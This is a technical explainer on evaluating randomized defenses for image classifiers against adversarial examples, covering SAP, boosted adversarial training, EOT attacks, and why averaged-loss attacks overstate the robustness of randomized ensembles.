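Most tests used a single-step attack, which moves every color value by the full budget in the direction of the gradient's sign. Against SAP, the attacker averaged the gradient over 100 random prunings, an early use of expectation over transformation (EOT). The unpruned network, a small ResNet-20, labeled 89.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 66.3% under attack at a budget of 1/255 and 56.4% at 2/255. SAP raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points at 1/255, 16.3 at 2/255 and 12.8 at 4/255. It lowered accuracy by 6.5 points on unaltered images and 5.2 points at 16/255.

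SAP also helped an adversarially trained network at large budgets, adding nearly 8 points at 16/255 and 32/255. On Atari games, it reduced agents' scores without an attack but raised them in almost every attacked setting.

Dhillon and colleagues tried several other sources of randomness, including dropout, random noise on weights or activations, and random pruning of weights. None matched SAP, and the researchers left the reason open. The argument for mixed strategies applies to those methods too, so it cannot explain why only SAP appeared to work.

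Another experiment used an iterative attack, which takes many small steps. The table gives accuracy in percent. The attacks in the third column estimated the gradient from ten random prunings at each step. Those in the last column used the gradient of the original, unpruned network.

| Budget | Unpruned network | SAP, attack on SAP | SAP, attack on unpruned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
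| 1/255 | 66.3 | 82.0 | 75.2 |
| 2/255 | 50.1 | 80.2 | 67.0 |
| 4/255 | 31.0 | 76.7 | 50.8 |

SAP's robust accuracy at 4/255 was at most 50.8%, its accuracy against an attacker who ignored the defense. Against an attacker who targeted the defense, its accuracy was 76.7%. That appears to be a 45-point gain over the unpruned network, but it mainly reflects a poor attack. Dhillon and colleagues explain that iterative attacks on SAP are noisier and require much more computation.

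In the single-step test, SAP's accuracy fell as the attacker sampled more prunings. Even with 1,000 samples, SAP still beat the unpruned network at the two smallest budgets. By the paper's estimate, an attack of that size on 512 images would take about six hours on eight graphics processors. An improved attack, which Dhillon and Carlini (2020) describe in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, later cut SAP's accuracy to 0.1%.

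SAP's results are hard to compare with those of later mixtures because Dhillon and colleagues averaged the output of several random passes before assigning a label. Their figures are therefore closer to those of an averaged ensemble than to those of a single random draw.

### How BAT builds its two members

BAT turns the mixture in Theorem 2 of Pinot and colleagues into a training procedure:

1. Train a network $f_1$ with adversarial training (AT), using 20 steps of PGD at the 8/255 budget.
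2. Attack $f_1$ on the training images, and keep the perturbed images with their true labels.
3. Train another network $f_2$ on these perturbed images in the ordinary way, without any new attacks.
4. For each input, use $f_1$ with probability 0.8 and $f_2$ with probability 0.2.

Step 3 substitutes for the defender's best response in the theorem. The training of $f_2$ does not protect it against perturbations aimed at $f_2$ itself. The low probability of sampling $f_2$ limits the damage, because an attacker who fools only $f_2$ succeeds 20% of the time.

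Pinot and colleagues chose the weight of 0.2 by trying a range of values. This takes little compute with two members, because neither network's training depends on the weight, so the same pair can be used for every value.

Boosted adversarial training (BAT) is named after boosting, a family of methods that train classifiers in sequence, each focusing on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. In BAT, these are adversarial examples. BAT samples one of its classifiers instead of combining them all by a weighted vote, as classical boosting does.

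The procedure extends to more members. At each round, the defender attacks the current mixture, trains a new network normally on the resulting images, and adds it with weight $w$ after multiplying all existing weights by $1-w$. With $w=0.2$, a third member would change the probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.64, 0.16 and 0.2. Searching for a good weight then takes a lot of computation, because the images used to train the third network depend on the weights of the first two, so every value of $w$ requires retraining all members from the third onward. Pinot and colleagues describe this version but tested only two members, as a proof of concept.

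The extended version resembles fictitious play, a method from 1951 for solving games by repetition. In each round, both players respond to the average of the opponent's past moves. The attacker in BAT likewise responds to the whole mixture built so far, but each new network is trained only against the latest attack. The weights also differ, since fictitious play counts all rounds equally, while BAT gives each new network the same fixed share of the mixture when it is added.

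Pinot and colleagues rejected fictitious play partly because its guarantees assume that a mixed equilibrium exists, which they had not proved for their game, and partly because it would take too much computation on images. They argue that Theorem 2 guarantees that BAT is at least as good as $f_1$, although their experiments do not meet the theorem's conditions.

### How Pinot and colleagues tested BAT

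The test used WideResNets, which are much larger than the ResNet-20 in the SAP experiments. The main attack was PGD with 100 steps, five times as many as in training. Pinot and colleagues ran it three times from random starting points and kept the best perturbation.

An attack on a mixture needs a single quantity to increase. For PGD, they averaged the members' scores using the sampling probabilities and computed the loss of that average:

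$$L\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\, s_i(x+\delta),\; y\Big)$$

The alternative is to compute each member's loss first and then average the losses:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, L\big(s_i(x+\delta),\; y\big)$$

They preferred to average the scores, as earlier work on randomized defenses had advised. Averaging scores suits a network with injected noise, whose scores stay in a similar range from one draw to the next. In a mixture, the scores of two separately trained networks can differ greatly in scale, so the larger ones may dominate the average. Pinot and colleagues noticed that averaging the loss led to better perturbations for some images. In their other attack, based on the Carlini-Wagner method, they therefore ran both versions and kept whichever perturbation caused the higher expected error.

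The Carlini-Wagner method does not limit perturbations to a fixed size, so the test applied a threshold to their $\ell_2$ length afterward. It discarded any perturbation longer than the threshold and scored the unaltered image instead. The largest threshold, 0.8, gives an $\ell_2$ ball with about the same volume as the $\ell_\infty$ ball used for PGD.

The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Data set | Method | No attack | $\ell_\infty$, 0.031 | $\ell_2$, 0.4 | $\ell_2$, 0.6 | $\ell_2$, 0.8 |
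|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Normal training | 88 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | AT | 83 | 42 | 60 | 47 | 35 |
| CIFAR-10 | BAT | 80 | 55 | 60 | 57 | 53 |
| CIFAR-100 | Normal training | 62 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | AT | 58 | 26 | 38 | 29 | 22 |
| CIFAR-100 | BAT | 56 | 40 | 45 | 41 | 38 |

Under PGD, BAT was 13 points more accurate than AT on CIFAR-10 and 14 points more accurate on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes. On unaltered images, it was two or three points less accurate. The gains under PGD are large given that the second network is trained only once and never attacked during training.

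Part of the 13-point gain comes from the choice of baseline. Pinot and colleagues selected the AT network in the table for its accuracy on unaltered images, but selected BAT's first member for its accuracy under attack. That member alone scored 46%, according to the supplement, so adding $f_2$ raised accuracy by 9 points. When they built a mixture on the 42% AT network instead, it reached 52%, a gain of 10 points.

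On CIFAR-10, BAT and AT tie at the smallest $\ell_2$ threshold, but when the threshold doubles, AT loses 25 points and BAT only 7. Pinot and colleagues conclude that BAT is especially strong when the attacker has a large budget. The same pattern would appear if the attack failed to use the extra budget. Because the test counts an attack as failed if its perturbation exceeds the threshold, a search that often overshoots on mixtures would also make BAT look robust.

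### Learning the sampling probabilities

Meunier and colleagues replaced BAT's fixed sampling probabilities with learned ones and adversarially trained every member. For each batch of data, their algorithm attacks the current mixture with ten steps of PGD, picks one member at random, and updates that member on the perturbed images. After about 50 updates per member, it adjusts the sampling probabilities, then resumes training the networks. With one member, the procedure is ordinary AT.

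The rule for adjusting the probabilities comes from their algorithm for a fixed set of classifiers. If $g_k$ is the average loss of member $k$ on the attacked images, the basic update is

$$\alpha \;\leftarrow\; \Pi_\Delta(\alpha-\eta\, g)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $\Pi_\Delta$ returns the nearest set of valid probabilities. Suppose that two members each have probability 0.5, their losses are 0.8 and 0.4, and $\eta$ is 0.1. Subtracting gives 0.42 and 0.46, which add up to only 0.88. The projection adds 0.06 to each, so the new probabilities are 0.48 and 0.52. The next attack targets this new mixture, and a member that gains probability also becomes a more attractive target.

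Because finding the worst perturbation for each image is NP-hard, Meunier and colleagues also propose a smoothed version that considers several perturbations at once. For perturbations $u_1,\dots,u_m$ of one image, it replaces the maximum expected loss with

$$\tau\,\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{\,\bar\ell(u_j)/\tau}\Big)$$

where $\bar\ell(u_j)$ is the mixture's expected loss under $u_j$ and $\tau$ controls the smoothing. For three perturbations with expected losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the formula gives 0.79 at $\tau=0.1$ and 0.89 at $\tau=0.01$, approaching the true maximum of 0.9. The smoothed objective is easier to minimize, because it changes gradually when a different perturbation becomes the worst.

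Smoothing still requires good perturbations. The theory draws them at random from the allowed ball, and its bound on the sampling error contains the factor $e^{M/\tau}$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss. In the CIFAR-10 experiments $\tau$ was 0.001, so this factor would be $e^{1000}$ even if $M$ were only 1, which is too large for the bound to be useful. Random points in a high-dimensional ball also rarely fool a network. In practice, Meunier and colleagues instead used five short PGD attacks per image. They found that smoothing made training more stable and improved robust accuracy.

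For the final evaluation, they attacked the expected loss of the mixture with AutoPGD, a version of PGD from AutoAttack that sets its own step sizes. They ran 100 steps from each of five starting points, with two surrogate losses, cross-entropy and the difference of logits ratio. The second loss depends on ratios of score differences, so multiplying all of a network's scores by a constant does not change it. This guards against the vanishing gradients that Croce and Hein had found in networks with very large scores.

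The mixtures' gain of about one point over AT did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images, but a gain this small is sensitive to how the networks are selected. Meunier and colleagues trained each configuration twice, reported the better run, and used the test images to choose which stage of training to keep. They treated the single-network baseline the same way, but two runs are too few to show how much of a one-point difference is due to chance. They also tested one and two WideResNets, which were more robust than the smaller ResNet-18 networks.

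### Why the results looked credible

By 2020, researchers had good reason to distrust new defenses. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had shown in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that defenses could appear robust merely because they deprived attacks of usable gradients. They broke most of the defenses proposed at the time, including some that relied on randomness, according to Dbouk and Shanbhag's *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), which later overturned the BAT results. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defenses from leading conferences, even though the designers of most had used adaptive attacks.

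Pinot and colleagues cite both studies and designed their evaluation in response. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks had defeated several earlier ensemble defenses, but distinguish BAT from those because it samples a member instead of taking a vote.

Their strongest argument was that attacks on BAT avoid the sampling noise that had weakened attacks on SAP. An attacker facing SAP has to estimate an average over a huge number of possible prunings, and a small sample gives a noisy or biased answer. BAT has only two members with known probabilities, so the attacker can run both networks and compute the average exactly. The evaluator can compute the expected accuracy the same way.

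They also ran the checks that Tramèr and colleagues recommend. Doubling the number of PGD steps to 200 did not lower accuracy further, and the loss had leveled off by the end of the attack. Adding a constant to the scores made no difference. Accuracy fell to zero with larger budgets, which they took as evidence against gradient masking. Pinot and colleagues published the claim, along with a theorem, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In a paper accepted at the same conference a year later, Meunier and colleagues used a stronger attack and claimed a much smaller gain.

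However, all of these checks vary the settings of one attack. Adding steps or increasing the budget cannot show whether a different objective would work better at the original budget. A comparison with attacks on the individual members could have shown this, and the published figures are enough to make a rough one.

PGD on $f_1$ alone leaves it correct on 46% of the CIFAR-10 images. On the other 54%, the attacker can make $f_1$ wrong, so the mixture is right at most 20% of the time, when it draws $f_2$. Even if the attacker does nothing to the remaining images and the mixture always labels them correctly, its accuracy is at most

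$$0.46\cdot 1+0.54\cdot 0.2\approx 0.57$$

The attack on the full mixture left it with 55%, so it did barely better than this one, which ignores $f_2$ completely. The attacker can also use the 46% of images on which $f_1$ holds out to attack $f_2$. If $f_2$ is as vulnerable as the normally trained network in the table, which scored 0%, the mixture's accuracy on those images drops to at most 80%. The overall limit is then

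$$0.46\cdot 0.8+0.54\cdot 0.2\approx 0.48$$

On that assumption, the reported 55% is at least seven points too high, and the mixture is at most about two points more robust than its first member.

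## Attacks that average over the defender's randomness, and what they miss

The PGD attack that left BAT with 55% accuracy followed the standard method for randomized defenses, expectation over transformation (EOT). For a mixture of two networks, an attacker can apply EOT without sampling error. The attack still missed perturbations that a simpler attack would have found, because it averaged a smooth substitute for the error rate rather than the error rate itself.

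### How EOT works

A randomized classifier computes a slightly different function each time it runs. Let $r$ be the random choices in one run, and let $h_r(x)$ be the quantity the attacker wants to increase, such as the loss. A naive attacker runs the classifier once, computes the gradient of $h_r$, and steps along it. Part of this gradient is the same in every run, but the rest depends on $r$, so the step partly exploits weaknesses that disappear when the defender runs the classifier again.

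EOT uses the average gradient instead:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r[h_r(x)] = \mathbb{E}_r[\nabla_x h_r(x)] \approx \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_x h_{r_j}(x)$$

The equality holds because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. At each step of PGD, the attacker does the following:

1. Draw $n$ independent settings $r_1,\dots,r_n$ from the defender's distribution.
2. Compute the gradient at the current perturbed input under each setting.
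3. Average the $n$ gradients.
4. Take an ordinary PGD step along the average, and project back into the allowed ball.
5. Draw new settings for the next step.

The number of samples, $n$, determines how much noise is left in the average. Suppose the gradient for one color value is 1 on average but varies between runs along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. A single sample has the correct sign 58% of the time, the average of 10 samples 74% of the time, and the average of 100 samples 98% of the time. The noise shrinks with the square root of $n$, while the computation grows in proportion to $n$.

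Drawing new settings at every step also helps, because errors in different steps partly cancel. An attacker who reuses a small fixed set of draws may find a perturbation that works only on that set. Athalye and colleagues found this problem in how Xie and colleagues evaluated their 2018 defense, which randomly resizes each image and adds a random border. Xie and colleagues had attacked a small, fixed group of resizing patterns, which left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and had dismissed an attack on more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used EOT over the whole distribution and reduced the accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked in all ten of ten trials.

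### The attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning

Athalye and colleagues also applied EOT to Stochastic Activation Pruning (SAP), which randomly removes activations. They averaged the gradient over ten random prunings at each step. They also had to fix exploding gradients, which occurred because the defense divides by numbers very close to zero. The attack cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Even when they counted an image as correctly classified if any of ten runs gave the right label, accuracy at 0.031 was below 10%.

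These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Dhillon and colleagues. Their iterative attack also averaged over ten prunings, but it left SAP with 76.7% accuracy at a budget of 4/255, or about 0.016. Dhillon and Carlini later explained much of the conflict in an erratum. Athalye and colleagues had tested their own reimplementation of SAP, with a flaw that weakened the defense, and their attack was not effective against a correct version.

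Dhillon and Carlini broke the correct version another way, using backward pass differentiable approximation. In this technique, the attacker runs the defense unchanged but replaces a troublesome operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. SAP is therefore broken, but not by EOT alone, since averaging over the randomness did not produce a useful gradient until the attackers also approximated the pruning operation.

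Athalye and colleagues changed how researchers test randomized defenses. According to *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), researchers are now required to check that a new randomized defense's apparent robustness does not come from unusable gradients.

### Where in the attack to average

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) showed that an evaluation can average over the randomness and still be too weak. One of its cases is Mixup Inference, which blends the input with randomly chosen images and averages the network's scores over the blends. Its designers attacked the defense by running PGD several times and averaging the resulting perturbations. The defended network kept about 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack, compared with 42.5% without the defense.

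Each of those PGD runs was ineffective on its own, and averaging their perturbations is unlikely to work much better. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through the whole blending procedure at every step, with new random images each time. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, which removed nearly all of the apparent gain.

Random restarts do not replace averaging either. ME-Net, another defense that Tramèr and colleagues examined, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its designers restarted their attack from several random points. Tramèr and colleagues note that this is typically not enough if the attack does not account for the randomness when computing the gradient at each step, because every run then follows unreliable directions.

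In another case, the designers used EOT but applied it to the wrong objective. Their defense adds random noise to an input and rejects the input if the network's scores change too much. They attacked it with PGD combined with EOT and reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. But PGD makes the network extremely confident in the wrong label, and such abnormal confidence also triggers the detector, even when the attack averages over the noise.

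Tramèr and colleagues therefore searched for perturbed images whose scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, and applied EOT to that objective. Every attack then fooled the classifier and evaded the detector. They concluded that EOT is not enough against a randomized defense unless the attacker also adapts the objective.

### Averaging losses, probabilities or scores

For a mixture such as BAT, the attacker can compute an EOT step exactly as a weighted sum of the members' gradients. This leaves no sampling error, so the quality of the attack depends on which quantity the attacker averages.

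Each member computes a score, called a logit, for every class, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The cross-entropy loss of member $i$ is $-\log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability it assigns to the true label. Pinot and colleagues considered averaging either the logits or the losses. The averaged-loss attack runs PGD on the average of the losses. An attacker can also average the softmax outputs by maximizing $-\log\sum_i \alpha_i p_i$.

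Dbouk and Shanbhag write in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that the PGD attack on BAT used the expected loss, but Pinot and colleagues confirm in their supplement that the attack averaged the logits.

The attack that Dbouk and Shanbhag study therefore closely resembles the original, and the difference has little effect on the conclusions. They tried both versions on BAT mixtures that they trained themselves and found little to no difference in robust accuracy.

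Averaging softmax outputs can give a very different result. Suppose there are two classes and the defender draws a robust network $f_1$ with probability 0.9 and a fragile network $f_2$ with probability 0.1. Perturbation A narrowly fools $f_1$ but not $f_2$. Perturbation B leaves $f_1$ correct and makes $f_2$ assign nearly all its probability to the wrong label.

| | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
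|---|---|---|
| Loss of $f_1$ | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Loss of $f_2$ | 0.1 | 15 |
| Averaged loss | 0.82 | 1.77 |
| Averaged probability of the true label | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Expected error | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Perturbation A is by far the better attack, but B has the higher averaged loss. A single member's loss has no upper limit, so a fragile network can dominate the average even if the defender rarely uses it. An attacker who averages softmax outputs would instead choose A, because a probability cannot fall below zero. Once $f_2$ assigns almost no probability to the true label, the attacker can lower the average probability further only by attacking $f_1$.

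In *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, Zhang and colleagues (2022) independently broke BAT with an attack that averages softmax outputs. BAT is a natural target for this attack because its second network has no protection against attacks aimed at it.

The gradients show the same contrast. With two classes, a member's influence on the direction of the step depends on its sampling probability, the gradient of its scores, and a factor that equals $1-p_i$ when the attacker averages losses and $p_i(1-p_i)$ when the attacker averages softmax outputs. For two equally likely members with $p=0.9$ and $p=0.01$, averaging losses makes this factor about ten times larger for the member that is already wrong, while averaging softmax outputs makes it about nine times larger for the member that is still right.

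In the softmax version, $p_i(1-p_i)$ is also close to zero for a member that is very confident in the true label. If all members are that confident, the attacker has almost no gradient to follow.

Results in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* suggest that a fragile second member distorted the averaged attacks on BAT. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained a BAT mixture of two small ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and chose the sampling probabilities that looked best under the averaged-loss attack. The first network received a weight of about 0.9. The mixture's robust accuracy under that attack was 61.10%, compared with 45.66% for the first network alone under ordinary PGD.

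An attack on the first network alone does better. By the same reasoning as for the original BAT figures, it leaves the mixture with an accuracy of at most $0.4566+0.5434\cdot 0.1\approx 0.51$. The averaged-loss attack therefore overstated the mixture's robustness by at least ten percentage points. Dbouk and Shanbhag's experiments agree with this estimate. When the first network's sampling probability was between 0.8 and 1, attacking it alone was much more effective than any attack that averaged losses or logits.

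### The gradient for linear members

The attacker wants to maximize the expected error, which is an average of the members' error counts, but PGD has to maximize an average surrogate loss instead. The perturbation that maximizes this average loss may not maximize the expected error, even when no single fragile member has a very large loss.

With one classifier and two classes, the cross-entropy loss exceeds $\log 2\approx 0.693$ exactly when the predicted label is wrong, so a perturbation that maximizes this surrogate loss fools the classifier if any perturbation does. The loss averaged over several members has no such threshold. An average of 0.5 could mean that every member is right, or that one is wrong and the others are very confident in the true label.

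Tramèr and colleagues had already described this kind of failure in general terms. They call a loss function consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. They point out that an attack with an inconsistent loss may fail even with a perfect optimizer, so more steps and better step sizes cannot fix the problem.

Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out the consequences for mixtures of linear classifiers with two classes, where the gradient has a simple form. Let the true label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let member $i$ return the sign of $f_i(x)=w_i^{\mathsf T}x+b_i$. Its loss is

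$$L_i(x)=\log\big(1+e^{-y f_i(x)}\big)$$

and differentiating gives

$$\nabla_x L_i=-y\,\lambda_i w_i,\qquad \lambda_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,y f_i(x)}}$$

The number $\lambda_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and is the probability that member $i$ assigns to the wrong label. The gradient of the averaged loss is therefore

$$g=-y\sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i\lambda_i w_i$$

This gradient is a weighted sum of the members' weight vectors. It has the same direction as the gradient for a single linear classifier with weight vector $\bar w=\sum_i\alpha_i\lambda_i w_i$. PGD uses only the gradient's direction, so it takes the same step against the ensemble as against that single classifier.

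The auxiliary-classifier theorem in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* states this for the whole attack. For any randomized ensemble of linear classifiers and any labeled input, the averaged-loss attack produces exactly the perturbations that PGD would produce against some sequence of single linear classifiers, one for each step. The classifier can differ between steps because the values of $\lambda_i$ change as the perturbation moves. These auxiliary classifiers need not be members of the ensemble, so the attacker may be attacking a classifier that the defender never uses.

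Dbouk and Shanbhag call an attack algorithm consistent if it always finds an allowed perturbation that fools at least one member when all members label the input correctly and such a perturbation exists. The perturbation need not be the best one. The inconsistency theorem, which follows from the analysis above, states that the averaged-loss attack is not consistent.

Their proof uses two members with opposite weight vectors. In one dimension, let $f_1(x)=x+1$ and $f_2(x)=-x+1$, with equal sampling probabilities, a positive input at $x=0$, and a budget of 2. Both members classify this input correctly. Moving it to $-2$ fools $f_1$, and moving it to $2$ fools $f_2$, so either move causes an error half the time. But at $x=0$ the two members are equally confident and their gradients point in opposite directions, so the gradients cancel when averaged and an attack that starts there never moves.

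This proves the theorem, but an attacker could avoid the problem in practice. If the attack starts slightly to the right of 0, $f_2$ is less confident than $f_1$, so its gradient is larger and pushes the input further right until $f_2$ is wrong. A random start would almost always break the tie. Showing that the averaged loss itself is a poor target requires an example where the loss is highest at a perturbation that fools none of the classifiers.

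### Two members at 120 degrees

Take two equally likely linear members that both label an input correctly. The boundary of each is at a distance of 0.8 from the input, and the budget is 1 in the $\ell_2$ norm, so the attacker can fool either one by moving straight toward its boundary. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the unit vectors in these two directions, with an angle of 120 degrees between them. If each weight vector has length 1, the loss of member $i$ under perturbation $d$ is

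$$L_i(d)=\log\big(1+\exp(u_i\cdot d-0.8)\big)$$

and the perturbation fools the member if $u_i\cdot d$ is greater than 0.8.

No allowed perturbation fools both members. That would require $(u_1+u_2)\cdot d$ to be greater than 1.6, but $u_1+u_2$ has length 1 at this angle, so the product cannot exceed 1. The best attack therefore fools one member and halves the accuracy.

If the attacker moves a distance of 1 along $u_1$, then $u_1\cdot d=1$ and $u_2\cdot d=-0.5$. The losses are

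$$\log(1+e^{0.2})\approx 0.798,\qquad \log(1+e^{-1.3})\approx 0.241$$

and their average is about 0.520. This perturbation fools the first member but makes the second more confident in the true label.

If the attacker instead moves along the bisector of the two directions, then $u_i\cdot d=0.5$ for both members, and each loss, like the average, is $\log(1+e^{-0.3})\approx 0.554$. This is the highest averaged loss in the ball, yet the perturbation stops 0.3 short of both boundaries. A perfectly optimized averaged-loss attack would therefore make the ensemble appear completely robust on this input, when its true accuracy under attack is 50%.

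Averaging at a different stage does not help in this example. The average probability of the wrong label is about 0.426 on the bisector and 0.382 along $u_1$, so an attacker who averages softmax outputs makes the same mistake. Averaging logits also leads the attacker to the bisector.

The angle between the members determines whether the averaged-loss attack works. The table keeps the distances and the budget the same.

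| Angle | Averaged loss on the bisector | Averaged loss toward one member | Error at the highest averaged loss | Highest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.727 | 0.676 | 1 | 1 |
| 90° | 0.648 | 0.585 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 120° | 0.554 | 0.520 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 180° | 0.371 | 0.476 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

At 60 degrees, the bisector crosses both boundaries, so averaging finds the best possible attack. This remains true up to about 74 degrees. At 180 degrees, moving toward one member's boundary means moving away from the other's, and the averaged loss is highest when the attacker targets only one member. The attack fails between about 74 and 180 degrees. That range includes 90 degrees, which is close to the angle between two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, such as the space of images.

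This matters for ensembles trained to push their members' gradients apart, so that a perturbation for one member is less likely to fool another. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag warn that such training can exploit the flaw and artificially raise a randomized ensemble's measured robustness. Widening the angles may also bring a real benefit, by removing perturbations that fool both members. In the table, the highest possible error falls from 1 to 1/2 as the angle grows from 60 to 90 degrees, but the error measured with the averaged-loss attack would fall from 1 to 0.

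Whether these attacks succeed also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all scores by 5 does not change any label, but in the 120-degree example it lowers the averaged loss on the bisector to 0.201 and raises it along $u_1$ to 0.657. The averaged-loss attack would then find a perturbation that fools one member. Averaging softmax outputs would also work at this scale, but averaging logits still would not.

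An attacker could rescale the scores for this reason, but the gradients vanish at very large scales, as Croce and Hein found for single networks.

An inconsistent objective can also work well. Tramèr and colleagues attacked EMPIR, a deterministic ensemble of three networks that decides by majority vote, by averaging the networks' softmax outputs. They knew this objective did not match the vote, since fooling two networks is enough, but the attack still reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 1.5%. This may be because fragile networks tend to share weaknesses, as in the 60-degree case, so one perturbation can fool several of them. The mismatch is more serious when the attacker can fool some members but not all, which is the situation randomized ensembles are designed to create.

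The theorems and the example show how the averaged-loss attack can fail, but they concern linear classifiers with two classes, and a deep network is roughly linear only over short distances. Measuring how often the attack fails on real images requires experiments.

### Why restarts made the attack weaker

When Dbouk and Shanbhag added random starts to the averaged-loss attack on their ResNet-20 BAT mixtures, the measured robust accuracy went up. This would be strange for a single network. Restarting PGD from several random points normally lowers measured robust accuracy or leaves it unchanged, because an extra attempt can succeed where the others failed. The table gives robust accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10, at budgets of 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 128/255 for $\ell_2$.

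| Averaged-loss attack | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| No random start | 61.10 | 69.21 |
| One random start | 62.80 | 69.28 |
| Ten random restarts | 62.95 | 70.14 |

With ten restarts, the attacker has ten perturbations for each image and must pick one. In this experiment, the attacker picked the one with the highest averaged loss, which can select the weaker perturbation. In the 120-degree example, if one run ends on the bisector with a loss of 0.554 and another ends along $u_1$ with a loss of 0.520, the attacker keeps the first, which fools neither member, and discards the second, which halves the accuracy. More restarts make it more likely that at least one run reaches the higher but useless loss.

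This explanation fits the $\ell_2$ column better than the $\ell_\infty$ column. Under $\ell_2$, almost all of the increase comes from going from one random start to ten, as expected if choosing by loss is the cause. Under $\ell_\infty$, most of the increase appears with a single random start, where there is no choice to make, and the other nine runs add only 0.15 points. The starting point itself evidently changes which perturbation the search finds, but the experiment does not show why that favors the defender. Still, ten times as much computation failed to strengthen the attack under either norm, which is hard to explain if a higher averaged loss reliably means a higher error rate.

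Tramèr and colleagues had cautioned that an attacker who repeats an attack on a randomized defense must choose carefully which perturbation to keep. For a finite mixture, the attacker can compute each perturbation's expected error exactly and keep the one whose expected error is highest. With that rule, extra runs can never weaken the attack. In their PGD evaluation of BAT, Pinot and colleagues instead kept the perturbation with the highest loss from three runs.

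Choosing among runs by expected error still cannot recover a perturbation that no run has produced. In the 120-degree example, every run that follows the averaged loss for long enough moves toward the bisector, so all ten could end there. The attacker would have to record each run's intermediate perturbations or search differently, as ARC and LCA do by targeting individual members or groups of members.

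## Attacks designed for mixtures of classifiers

The averaged-loss attack can end up between two members' boundaries without crossing either, because a high average loss doesn't guarantee that any member is wrong. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) addressed this problem a year before Pinot and colleagues published BAT. Dbouk and Shanbhag later designed ARC, which attacks members one at a time, and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues designed LCA, which builds a group of members that a single perturbation can fool.

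### Attacking several classifiers as a game

Perdomo and Singer consider a defender who may use any classifier from a fixed set, and an attacker who must prepare for all of them. The attacker may also randomize. The aim is to find a distribution $\rho$ over allowed perturbations that works as well as possible against whichever classifier resists it best:

$$\max_{\rho}\;\min_{i}\;\Pr_{\delta\sim\rho}\big[f_i(x+\delta)\ne y\big]$$

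Their algorithm solves this game by repetition:

1. Give every classifier the same probability.
2. Find the perturbation with the highest expected error against the current mixture.
3. Lower the probability of each classifier that this perturbation fooled, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then attack with a random choice among all the perturbations found.

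Meunier and colleagues' algorithm for a fixed set of classifiers is similar in structure to Perdomo and Singer's, but they keep the probabilities as a defense instead of the perturbations as an attack.

An attacker who faces a randomized ensemble with published probabilities needs only step 2, because the defender can no longer change the probabilities. Step 2 is also the hard part. For linear classifiers, the decision boundaries divide the input space into regions where every classifier's label stays the same. The attacker can check which regions they can reach within the perturbation budget and choose the one with the highest expected error. With two classes, there may be 32 regions to check for five classifiers, but more than a billion for thirty.

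To avoid this search, Perdomo and Singer use the reverse hinge loss. With a true label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and a classifier that returns the sign of $f(x)$, it is

$$\ell_{\text{rev}}(f,x,y)=\max\{\,y f(x),\,0\,\}$$

The attacker tries to minimize this loss, which is positive while the classifier is right and zero once it is wrong. Unlike with cross-entropy, a fooled member adds nothing to the gradient, so the attack concentrates on the members that are still right.

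For linear classifiers, the weighted sum of these losses is convex, so PGD can get as close as desired to its minimum, which is zero if some allowed perturbation fools every classifier. If no such perturbation exists, the attack can fail in the same way as the averaged-loss attack. In the earlier example of two members at 120 degrees, minimizing the average reverse hinge loss leads to the bisector, where the loss is 0.3 and both members are right, rather than to the perturbation that fools one of them, where the loss is 0.65.

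Perdomo and Singer's results show this weakness. They trained five linear classifiers on handwritten digits, using a different random quarter of the pixels for each, and chose a budget at which no single perturbation was sure to fool all five. When they played the full game with an exact search in step 2, an evenly weighted mixture had 13.4% accuracy. With the reverse hinge loss in step 2, it had 34.6%, slightly more than the 31.4% it had under a simple attack on the average of the five classifiers.

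For neural networks, they replace $yf(x)$ with the gap between the true label's score and the highest other score, and compress the loss to between 0 and 1. They tested this on 100 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, using five publicly available networks with no adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Attack | Even mixture | Best network for each image |
|---|---|---|
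| Best attack on a single network | 70.2 | 99 |
| Attack on the averaged scores | 26.2 | 55 |
| One perturbation, reverse hinge loss | 16.2 | 36 |
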